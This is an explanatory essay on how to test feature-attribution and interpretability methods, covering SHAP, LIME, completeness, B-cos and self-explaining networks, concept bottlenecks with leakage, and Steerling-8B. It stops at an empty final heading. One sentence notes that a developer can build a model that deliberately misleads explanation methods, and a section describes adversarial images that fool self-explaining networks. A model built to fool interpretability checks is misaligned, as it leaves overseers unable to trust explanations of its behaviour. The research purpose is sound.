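When features interact in a model, different explanation methods can produce different curves even if each is calculated exactly. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) generated 50,000 records from a known formula with ten features, two of which had no effect on the output. They trained a neural network on the records and explained it with partial dependence, with SHAP values averaged into one curve per feature, and with distillation, which trains an additive model to imitate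 the network's outputs.

The formula included the interactions *x*₁*x*₂ and |*x*₃|^(2|*x*₄|), with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any fixed *x*₁, the product *x*₁*x*₂ averages to zero, so it doesn't affect the curve for either feature. The other interaction averages to 1/(2|*x*₄| + 1), which adds a sharp peak to the curve for *x*₄ because it is 1 at *x*₄ = 0 and falls to 1/3 at either end. All three methods included interactions of this second kind in their curves, but each allocated them slightly differently. Tan and colleagues consider all the allocations valid and see no way to measure which is best.

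We can still measure how much of the network's output a set of curves leaves out. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, report the typical gap between the curves' total and the network's output:

| Method | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 0.15 |
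| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 0.16 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 0.16 |

On the rentals, all three gaps are more than twice the network's prediction error of 0.38, so none of these methods describes the network well with one curve per feature. The choice of method matters a great deal on the loan scores and hardly at all on the credit data. The large SHAP gaps come from averaging, which discards the differences between people with the same feature value. Before averaging, the individual SHAP values predicted the rentals about as well as the network did.

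The formula that generated the data is also a poor standard for judging an explanation, because the network may not have learned it. A curve that differs from the formula may correctly describe the network's mistake. For a version of the formula without interactions, Tan and colleagues' larger network had a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for an additive model trained directly on the data.

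In another experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of bicycle rentals in the data whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, and retrained the network. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature, as it should, but also in the curve for "feeling temperature", whose correlation with temperature is 0.988. They take this as a sign that explanations spread effects across correlated features. But the network may equally have learned to use both temperatures, in which case the curves were right. The experiment can't show which is true, because nobody can read the network to see how it uses the two features.

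### From simple models to large networks

The main limit of tests on glass-box models is that an explainer that succeeds on a model with few interactions may still fail on a network with many, where there are no true contributions to compare its output with. Grouping interacting features doesn't help, since in most deep networks every feature would fall into one group. Carmichael and Scheirer, and Rahnama and colleagues, argue that failure is more informative than success, because a method that can't explain a simple model is unlikely to explain a complicated one well. This is reasonable if the failure is real and not caused by mismatched baselines.

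The test is still useful for checking settings. An analyst can fit an additive model to the same records as the black box and explain both with the same number of samples and the same background data. If the estimates are inaccurate for the additive model, the settings need adjusting before anyone relies on them for the black box.

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by changing something inside the network and measuring the response. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of steering those features. The correlation between the sizes of the scores and effects was 0.26 in tests with a linear model and 0.28 in tests with a small neural network. Their directions were not significantly correlated in either case.

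In the linear tests, the model's plain weights did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. This is consistent with the case against using coefficients to judge explanations, because steering changes a feature and a weight gives the effect of that change on the output. If a feature has a positive weight but is below its average, its SHAP value is negative, even though raising the feature would raise the output.

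### Removing features

When the true contributions are unknown, a common check is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this check comprehensiveness, and calls the companion check, which keeps only the top features, sufficiency. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness for many models of nearly equal accuracy, using a rank-based score on which random explanations get about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the eleven chemical features are correlated.

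A low score on a check like this can result from a flaw in the check rather than in the explanation. Removing a feature means replacing its value, often with the average, which can create an unrealistic input. If the person's value is already average, nothing changes and the feature looks irrelevant. Even a correct SHAP value needn't equal the drop, as the hospital alarm example shows. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that such measures have severe limitations, though researchers widely apply them to SHAP and LIME.

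Removal checks can also fail to distinguish between different explanations. Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and a third method had identical removal scores for naive Bayes on a human-resources dataset, although the three ranked the features differently.

When the model is available, a stricter check is to use the explanation as a rule and look for people it gets wrong. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) did this with a readable model on three lending datasets. LIME's explanations of positive predictions had a false positive rate of 19.8% on the FICO data, 15.7% on German credit records and 3.3% on the third dataset. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had a false positive rate of zero.

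### Changing the random seed

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured SHAP's sampling error by rerunning it on the same model and person. The top-ranked features, including the first, often changed between runs, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. Ordinary distance measures understated these changes, because a small difference in SHAP values can swap two features in the ranking. A notice that gives a loan applicant only the top reasons should therefore be based on several runs.

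When a model is retrained with a new seed, the explanations can differ because the models do, so retraining doesn't isolate the error of the estimate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data and found that the SHAP order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, which rose to 37% when the test data also varied. In simulations, the instability of single models grew with the correlation between features. By contrast, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found an average rank correlation between runs of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks on data from elite football. Since instability is not inevitable, it is worth measuring for each dataset.

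Stable explanations can still be wrong. A program that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would pass any seed test perfectly.

### Comparing methods with each other

Analysts also run several explainers and check whether they agree. In their 2021 paper, Carmichael and Scheirer cite a study that found that explanations often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the disagreements. Some disagreements are only apparent, because the methods use different baselines or measure different things, such as slopes and contributions. Matching the baselines before comparing the explanations removes some of these.

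Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because two methods can miss the same thing. On the 50–50 ward, LIME and SHAP both rank fever and low blood pressure equally, and neither shows that the alarm needs both. A developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads explanation methods, and several of them may then give the same false explanation.

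## Why contributions that add up exactly may prove nothing

Many explanation methods guarantee that their contributions add up to the model's output, a property called completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) defines this more precisely. The contributions must sum to the model's output for one person minus a baseline, which is the model's average output over a reference population. SHAP values meet this definition, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves the same property for a new method for explaining neural networks.

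A correct total is hardly evidence that the individual contributions are right, because anyone can produce contributions that add up to the correct total for any model without knowing how the model works.

### A recipe that works for any model

Suppose a model *f* takes *d* features, none of which is zero for the person in question. Give feature *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / (*d* *x*ᵢ)

and multiply it by the feature's value. The *x*ᵢ cancels, so every contribution is *f*(*x*)/*d*, and the *d* contributions add up to *f*(*x*). If a black-box credit model with 23 features returns a log-odds score of −0.46, each feature contributes −0.02. The applicant gets 23 equal reasons with a perfect total, and whoever wrote them needed only the score and the number of features.

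Someone can just as easily invent unequal contributions that add up, by choosing any values for 22 of the features and letting the last one make up the difference. Someone whose contributions don't add up can also rescale them until they do. *Causal Integrated Gradients* avoids such rescaling and reports the remaining gap, part of which arises because the method approximates an integral in a finite number of steps. The gap is worth reporting because a large one means that the calculation went wrong, but a gap of zero means only that the arithmetic worked.

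Contributions can also add up exactly to the output of the wrong model. Some methods first build a simpler stand-in for the black box and then explain the stand-in. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) points out that contributions can sum perfectly to the stand-in's output and still miss the black box's output by as much as the stand-in does. If the stand-in predicts a 30% risk for a patient and the black box predicts 45%, the contributions add up to 30%, which is not the prediction being used.

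### One product, three explanations

A very small model shows what a correct total leaves out. Let *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, and take the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. Here are three complete explanations, with the loss each one predicts if a feature drops to zero:

| Contributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Total | Predicted loss if *x*₁ = 0 | Predicted loss if *x*₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
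| 0 and 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Actual loss | | 6 | 6 |

The recipe gives the equal split, and so does SHAP if the baseline is zero for both features. None of the three splits predicts both losses, and no other split could, because it would need contributions of 6 and 6, which add up to 12.

Multiplying each feature's slope by its value does give those contributions. At (2, 3), the output rises by 3 for each unit of *x*₁ and by 2 for each unit of *x*₂, so each feature contributes 6. The slopes also predict the effect of changing either feature alone by any amount. For example, raising *x*₁ from 2 to 3 raises the output from 6 to 9. But the contributions total 12 and the output is 6, so with one number per feature, we have to choose between contributions that add up to the output and contributions that predict the effect of changing a feature. Giving the pair its own contribution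 removes the conflict. If each feature contributes 0 and the pair contributes 6, the total is right, and removing either feature also removes the pair's 6.

An explanation has agreement if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes a feature. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes a family of tests for this called sensitivity-*N*. Contributions pass if, for every set of *N* features, their sum equals the change in output when those features are removed. The survey also calls this property "completeness", but the two are the same only when *N* is the total number of features. The three splits above pass for *N* = 2 and fail for *N* = 1.

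*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as a requirement, after showing that demanding it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers methods that are complete and that also handle each feature separately when a model has no interactions. It proves that, for moderately flexible models, one cannot conclude without strong assumptions about the data or the training that such contributions let a user predict the model's response to changes better than by guessing. Even for some very simple models, these predictions are often wrong, because contributions measured against a baseline needn't describe how the model behaves near the input being explained.

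### Exact sums for networks nobody can read

The recipe is a trick, but the outputs of real neural networks can also be split into contributions that add up exactly. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. One such unit can run the hospital alarm that goes off only for patients with both a fever and low blood pressure. It computes 2 × fever + 2 × low pressure − 3, which is 1 for a patient with both signs and negative for everyone else.

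For the patient with both signs, the unit's score is exactly the sum of +2 for the fever, +2 for low blood pressure and −3 for the constant. If the fever goes away, the remaining contributions add up to −1, but the unit's actual score is 0. A different unit that computes fever + low pressure − 1 gives every patient the same score as the first unit does, but its contributions for this patient are +1, +1 and −1.

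The same thing works for a network of any size. Once we know the input, we know which units are on and which are off. The units that are on pass their sums along unchanged, so all that remains is multiplying by fixed numbers and adding constants. The whole calculation collapses into

*f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)*x* + *b*(*x*)

For a network with one layer of ReLU units, *W*(*x*) = *W*₂*D*(*x*)*W*₁, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights before and after that layer, and *D*(*x*) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A network with 1,000 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each with its own *W*(*x*).

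These weights are more informative than the recipe's, because they stay valid for nearby inputs until some unit switches on or off. But Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) note in *B-cos Networks* that people generally don't find them intuitive and that they typically do poorly on quantitative tests of explanations. The constant *b*(*x*) is also a problem, because it belongs to no feature. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that for networks of this kind, a map of contributions generally can't be complete if it depends on the input only through which units are on, though networks without constants are an exception.

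Large language models have more complicated units, but their calculations can also be written as exact sums. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) did this for models with up to 70 billion parameters, using one term for each piece of the input text. The relative error was about one in a million at standard numerical precision.

The method freezes part of each unit's calculation. One common unit outputs *z* × *s*(*z*), where *s* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At *z* = 2, *s* is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Golden treats 0.88 as a constant weight, which correctly gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. But the true slope of the unit at that point is 1.09, so the frozen weight mispredicts the effect of even tiny changes in *z*. For a single unit, this is the same recipe as before, with the weight equal to the output divided by the input.

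Golden states that the sum holds only for the exact text that produced it. In one of the smaller models, the weights for each piece of text form a 3,072-by-3,072 table, or about 9.4 million numbers. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of the strongest patterns in these tables correspond to sensible words, such as "bridge" and "most". Those patterns may be useful leads, but the exact total doesn't show that they matter, so we would have to test them separately.

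### Why the sum means something in an additive model

In the additive model of heart-attack risk, the constant was −2.0, and one patient's blood pressure and age contributed +0.5 and +0.8, for a total of −0.7. If someone swapped the two contributions by mistake, the total would still be −0.7, so checking this patient's total would not reveal the error.

A second patient can show that the swapped explanation is wrong. Suppose this patient is the same age but has a blood pressure that contributes nothing. The model returns −2.0 + 0.8 = −1.2, but the swapped explanation put age at +0.5, which would give −1.5. This test works because an additive model has only one function for age and uses it for every patient. The test can't refute the recipe, because the recipe generates new weights for each patient.

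That restriction makes the sum informative. If the table lists a contribution of +0.8 for age 68 and +0.2 for age 50, the log-odds should differ by 0.6 between any two patients of those ages who are otherwise alike, and anyone who can query the model can check this. The reader does need the table, though, because the +0.8 alone doesn't show what the model would do at 67 or 69.

### Self-explaining neural networks

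Additive models give up interactions in exchange for fixed functions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wanted the form of a sum without losing the flexibility of a deep network. In its simplest version, their model computes

*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)*x*₁ + θ₂(*x*)*x*₂ + … + θ_d(*x*)*x*_d

where a neural network chooses the weights θ afresh for each input. They say themselves that without further constraints this is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. The recipe shows why, since *f*(*x*)/(*d* *x*ᵢ) is a permissible choice of weights.

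Their constraint is that the weights should change slowly from one input to the next. During training, they add a penalty to the model's loss:

λ ‖∇*f*(*x*) − θ(*x*)‖

Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the list of the model's true slopes, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the weights were constant, they would equal the slopes and the penalty would be zero. For the product *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (2, 3), the true slopes are 3 and 2:

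| Contributions | Weights θ | Difference from the slopes | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 2.0 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 and 2 | 3 and 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.8 |

The contributions in all three explanations add up exactly, yet the penalty is above zero for each of them. A low penalty means that the weights correctly predict the effect of small changes to the input, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret the weights. For example, a ReLU network without constant terms has a penalty of zero almost everywhere, because the weights in its explanation are its slopes.

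For images, where one pixel means little, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the raw features with a small number of learned concepts *h*(*x*), such as types of pen stroke. On handwritten digits, the model was 99.11% accurate without the penalty and 98.7% accurate with the strongest one they tried. When they added slight noise to an image of a digit, a conventional network's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations of its prediction changed considerably. In a worst-case test on several datasets, the self-explaining networks gave far more stable explanations than all the other methods. Some of the gap may be sampling error, because LIME and SHAP had only 100 samples per explanation.

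Their test of faithfulness is less convincing. They removed a feature by setting its weight to zero, then compared the fall in the predicted probability with the feature's stated relevance. Setting a weight to zero removes exactly that feature's contribution from the sum, whatever it is. In the product example, an explanation that assigns 6 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂ would pass perfectly, because deleting the first weight lowers the output by 6 and deleting the second changes nothing. But if we set *x*₂ itself to zero and let the network recompute its weights, the output also falls by 6.

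Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, also found a gap in the stability guarantee. The penalty keeps the weights stable but not the concepts. They altered images of digits so that the predicted digit stayed the same but the concepts changed. The network still classified one altered 9 as a 9, with nearly the same weights, but the image's concept values were close to those of a 2.

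The usual measure of stability can hide the problem. It divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so a bigger jump in the concepts improves the score. PrototypeDL, a model that compares an image with learned examples, has constant weights and so gets a perfect score, even though a small alteration to an image of a 2 led it to pick a 0 as the most similar example.

The contributions still added up in these attacks, and they may have described the network correctly, if it really did reach "9" using concepts typical of a 2. But a reader can't assume that the explanation of one image applies to an almost identical one.

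*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) makes the related objection that the penalty ties the explanation to the slopes at a single point, which often differ from the result of fitting a simple model to a wider neighbourhood, as LIME does. According to *Q-SENN* (2023), the original networks also lacked accuracy and did not extend to data more complex than handwritten digits. Q-SENN, a successor that works on large collections of photographs, assigns about five learned features to each class, which is a step back towards fixed weights. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the original idea and reports performance close to the best available, but the quality of the explanations depended on λ, which the researchers had to tune by trial and error.

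### B-cos networks

Böhle and colleagues designed a network whose architecture guarantees an exact sum, and then gave it a reason to learn weights that people can recognise. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to a total length of 1, then shrinks the output if the weights and the input point in different directions:

output = |*c*|^(B−1) × (*ŵ* · *x*)

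Here *ŵ* is the scaled list of weights, *c* is the cosine of the angle between *ŵ* and the input, and B is a number the designer sets. Suppose B = 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (1, 0) give *ŵ* · *x* = 3 and *c* = 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so *c* = 1 and the output is 5, the largest possible for this input.

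For a given input, the shrinking factor is a fixed number, so the unit computes a weighted sum. In the first case, its effective weights are (0.6, 0). A network of stacked layers of these units computes *W*(*x*)*x*, as with ReLU units but without a leftover constant. Completeness therefore follows from the architecture. It would also hold for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that the network has learned anything a person would recognise.

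The main addition in B-cos networks is what their designers call alignment pressure. The network can produce a large output only if its weights line up with the input. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so the weights come to resemble patterns typical of that class. When Böhle and colleagues drew the weights as pictures, the pictures looked like the objects in the photographs. The network also receives the complement of every colour, because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could not contribute.

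To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid, asked for the evidence for one class at a time, and measured how much of the positive contribution fell on the right photograph. On photographs from a large dataset, B-cos explanations came close to the best possible score and beat every post-hoc method they tried. A complete explanation can easily fail this test by putting its contributions in the wrong place. The test assumes that the network relied on the right photograph, which is plausible because they used only images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence.

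Adding up exactly is not what makes B-cos explanations better. The sum is just as exact at B = 1, where the shrinking factor disappears, yet on small colour photographs contributions landed in the right place significantly more often as B increased. *B-cos LM* (2025) similarly found that, in language models, weights of the form *W*(*x*) taken from a conventional model gave less faithful explanations than those from a B-cos model.

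Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, extend the design to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. They also argue that alignment gives the contributions content "beyond formal exactness", and note that the weights of ReLU networks lack this alignment. In one test, the correct label depended on eight known atoms, which were compared with the eight atoms that each explanation ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0.96 for B-cos and 0.83 for integrated gradients, the best of the other methods. However, integrated gradients was applied to a conventional network, so the difference may be partly due to the networks.

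Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap measures plausibility (how well an explanation matches the known reason for the label), not faithfulness (whether it describes the model). They say that faithfulness is "established by construction" and leave separate tests of it to future work, but the construction only establishes that the contributions add up exactly.

### Checking a glass box against itself

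Suppose three developers each build a self-explaining model that computes *x*₁ × *x*₂. The first uses the weights (*x*₂, 0), the second (0, *x*₁) and the third (*x*₂/2, *x*₁/2). The models give the same output for every input. At (2, 3), the first reports contributions of 6 and 0, the second 0 and 6, and the third 3 and 3. All three explanations score 100% when compared with their own model's weights, even though they contradict one another.

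SHAP can be scored in the same way. With a baseline of zero, it gives contributions of 3 and 3, which match the third model perfectly but have a cosine distance of 0.29 from either of the others. All three models compute the same function and SHAP gives the same answer for each, so the scores differ only because the developer wrote the function differently.

A check is trivially self-consistent if every explanation of the same form would pass it, whatever the model does. Comparing a glass box's explanation with the model's own weights is such a check, so a score of 100% can't show that the explanation is better than a post-hoc one. This doesn't undermine Carmichael and Scheirer's tests of SHAP and LIME on additive models, because those explainers could fail, and many did. The tests also have a right answer to compare with, since the one-feature functions of an additive model without interactions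 are unique up to constants. But it would be a mistake to include the additive model's own explanation in the comparison and treat its perfect score as evidence that it is better.

A definition can be circular in the same way. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a list of axioms, including completeness. They prove that B-cos networks satisfy these axioms, but the proof holds *W*(*x*) fixed, and a user needs to know whether the weights stay fixed when the input changes. They also ran an experimental test.

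Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention. They also describe an assumption behind many tests: a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The three developers' models fail that test at once. (Jacovi and Goldberg collect such assumptions without endorsing all of them.)

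The contributions in a small additive model are easy to verify by changing one feature, looking up its new contribution, and checking whether the output changes by the difference between the old and new contributions. A deep network whose weights depend on the input needs much more testing.

Built-in explanations do have a real advantage. Wolf and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods introduce approximation errors for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, while contributions read from the architecture do not. Two runs of SHAP can put an applicant's reasons in a different order, but reading the same weights twice gives the same list. Exactness removes this source of error, but it doesn't show whether the contributions predict anything.

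### Checks that can fail

A simple way to find out whether a check is worth running is to try it on the equal split, which gives every feature the same contribution:

| Check | Equal split | Additive model's own curves |
|---|---|---|
| The contributions add up | Passes | Pass |
| They match the explanation's own weights | Passes | Pass |
| Similar inputs get similar contributions | Passes where the output is smooth | Pass where the curves are smooth |
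| They predict the effect of changing a feature | Usually fails | Pass |
| A person can use them to forecast a new case | Usually fails | Pass if the person can read them |

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it predicts the effect of an intervention, but removing part of an input often creates something the model has never seen. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) solved this problem with 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and the program can redraw the same scene without one of them. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the model was already familiar with such images. Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time, measured how far the score for the bird's species fell, and checked whether ranking the parts by these drops gave the same order as the explanation.

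Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. Across several kinds of test, B-cos did better on average than competing methods on the same type of network. But every method, including B-cos, was weak on the ranking test, which the researchers call correctness. The contributions in B-cos add up exactly by design, but they did not reliably rank the parts by how much the model depended on them. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a map with one number per region may be too crude for these models. The product example supports this, since removing parts one at a time treats them as independent.

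Checking whether similar inputs get similar explanations is a weaker test. Jacovi and Goldberg note that it is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs. The equal split passes the test wherever the model's output changes smoothly. A correct explanation can also fail it. If a risk model's output jumps at age 65, for example, its explanations for patients aged 64 and 65 should differ. A sudden change in the explanation is most suspicious when the output hardly changes, but even then the model may have reached nearly the same output in a different way.

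The remaining check is to have people predict the model's output. In one version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's decision. This is too easy when the contributions are complete, because people can add them up to get the answer. A better test is to show people explanations for some patients and have them predict the model's output for another. An additive model's curves contain everything needed for that prediction, though people may still misread them.

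People should be asked to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though they had learned nothing from the explanations about how the classifier works.

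## Checking what learned concepts mean in image and language models

A points table works because someone has already measured its inputs. A photograph has only pixels, and a single pixel's contribution explains very little. A concept bottleneck is a neural network that first turns an image or text into a list of named quantities and then predicts from them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to Koh and colleagues (2020). In the original version, the prediction is a weighted sum of the named quantities.

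Here is an invented example, in which a network estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant:

| Concept | Value computed from the image | Weight | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| Irregular margin | 0.80 | 4.0 | +3.2 |
| Calcium deposits | 0.10 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | +1.4 |

The total corresponds to a risk of 80%. A radiologist who sees that the margin is smooth can set the value for "irregular margin" to 0, which lowers the risk to 14%. The calculation from the concept values to the risk is exact. But the 0.80 for "irregular margin" came from a deep network that nobody can read, so the table can't show which image features produced it or whether "irregular margin" is a good name for them.

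### Leakage

Suppose another patient's lesion has an equally irregular margin, but the image came from a scanner that the hospital reserves for its most worrying cases. The network gives the margin a value of 0.95, which raises its contribution by 0.6 to +3.8 and multiplies the odds of malignancy by 1.8. This increase comes from the scanner, but a test that rounds concept values to yes or no would still mark both patients' values as correct.

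Leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021, occurs when a unit labelled with one concept also carries other information. It arises because the model is trained to predict accurately, and a value anywhere between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes or no. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The unit's contribution would still correctly predict the effect of editing it, so a test of agreement between the two would not reveal that the label is wrong, or at least incomplete.

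Detecting leakage requires holding the named concept constant while varying something else. In the lesion example, the hospital could image the same lesions on both scanners and compare the margin values. For the "sports" unit, one could take texts that people judge to be equally about sport and test whether the unit's values predict gender better than chance. If they do, the unit also encodes information about gender.

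Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the two halves separately. The concept network learns only from human labels for the concepts, so the diagnosis gives it no reason to encode the scanner. The final sum also learns from the human labels, which are all 0 or 1, so it can't learn to exploit the difference between 0.80 and 0.95. (It still receives such values once the model is in use. Rounding them would remove the difference, but it would also hide any real doubt about the margin.)

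A strict bottleneck loses whatever the chosen concepts leave out, which can make predictions worse. Many designers therefore add a side channel that carries unlabelled information past the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls these designs hybrid concept bottlenecks. The side channel reduces the pressure on concept units to carry extra information, but the model can then send information about margins through the side channel and barely use the unit labelled "irregular margin".

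CB-LLM, a 2025 design for language models, counters this with adversarial training, which removes information about the concepts from the side channel. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a list of numbers. Gao and colleagues say this captures nuances that a single number would lose, but it also leaves more room for information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

### Prototype networks

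A prototype network explains its output with examples. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) describes one for the concept "round", with an apple and a ball as positive examples and a fridge and a book as negative ones. The network compares a new object with all four, and if the object is closer to the fridge and the book, the value for "round" is near 0.

Readers can inspect the comparison, but the network learned its own measure of similarity. It might rate a red brick as similar to the apple because of its colour, and a reader who sees only "similar to this apple" would assume that the match was based on shape. The earlier attack on PrototypeDL, where a slightly altered 2 was matched most closely to a stored 0, exploited this kind of mismatch between the network's measure and a person's. A useful check is to change an object's colour and shape separately and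 see which change lowers its similarity to the apple.

### How Steerling-8B splits an output

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, puts a hybrid concept bottleneck into a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model writes by filling in hidden tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, a conventional network produces a hidden state *h*, a long list of numbers that summarises the context. The concept module then writes this list as a sum:

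*h* = Σ *a*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *b*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the known concepts, which were named before training. Each has an activation *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a direction *K*ᵢ, a list of numbers that is the same for every text. The second sum covers the unknown concepts, which the model developed during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

To score a candidate token, the model multiplies *h* by a fixed list of weights for that token. The resulting score, called a logit, therefore splits into the same parts. Here is an invented example for the word "goal":

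| Part | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|
| Known: football (activation 0.9 × effect 2.0) | +1.8 |
| Known: formal tone (activation 0.5 × effect −0.4) | −0.2 |
| Unknown concepts | +0.9 |
| Residual | +0.3 |
| Total | 2.8 |

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, so the full list is long but manageable. A positive contribution to a word's logit doesn't necessarily make the word more likely, because its probability also depends on the logits of all the other words. If the football concept adds 1.8 to the logit of "goal" and 2.5 to the logit of "match", it favours "match" over "goal". A good explanation of why the model chose one word should therefore compare that word with a plausible alternative.

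The split of the hidden state *h* into concepts and a residual is exact because the model defines the residual as *h* minus all the concepts. In Barbiero's version of the code, one line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state and the next adds them back. The sum would still equal *h* if the activations were random numbers, because the residual makes up the difference. Anyone who edits a concept therefore has to keep the old residual, since recomputing it would cancel the edit.

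Whether the concepts affect the model's output therefore depends on training. Guide Labs penalises the model when its known concepts don't match the labels on the text, and trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss. It also randomly deletes part of the residual during training to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

### Where the 33,732 names come from

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, which a language model named. A smaller model then labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages.

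These labels are rough. When a language model rated their relevance on new passages, the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also apply to whole passages, so Steerling-8B must learn which words express a concept. If a passage has two hidden words with football activations of 0.5 and 0.6, training treats the probability that football appears at all as 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Activating the concept strongly at only one of the two words would satisfy the label equally well.

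### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. The architecture guarantees some of them, but others need evidence:

| Condition | What it requires | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts take part in computing the output | The architecture |
| Agreement | Contributions predict the effect of an edit, within a stated tolerance | The architecture for edits at the concept layer; tests for other edits |
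| Validity | Training prepared the model for the edit | The training method, plus tests |
| Interpretation | Each name correctly describes what its unit encodes | Tests |
| Coverage | Concepts account for a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | Measurement |

The explanation matches the model exactly at the concept layer. If someone raises the football activation from 0.9 to 1.0 and holds everything else fixed, the logit for "goal" rises by exactly 0.2. But the match would be exact for any direction, whatever its name. It also doesn't predict the effect of removing football from the text, because that changes the hidden state and with it the other concepts and the residual.

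Validity addresses the problem of unrealistic inputs. To measure the influence of a word in the prompt, Steerling-8B compares it with the marker that stands for a hidden word. The model saw this marker constantly during training, so it is a more sensible baseline than an all-black picture is for an image model. The resulting scores for input words are still estimates, since they come from integrated gradients. (The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, but Guide Labs is careful to say that similarity doesn't show that those passages caused it.)

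Concept edits at first failed on validity, because some concepts could not be switched on. Guide Labs tried to steer the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. About a third of the less common concepts never switched on at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of such additions in training, so it trained the model further with some included. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average presence of the target concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this extra training, asking for the concept in the prompt had produced a lower presence score than steering, 0.91, but much better text, at 1.59.

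### Do the names fit?

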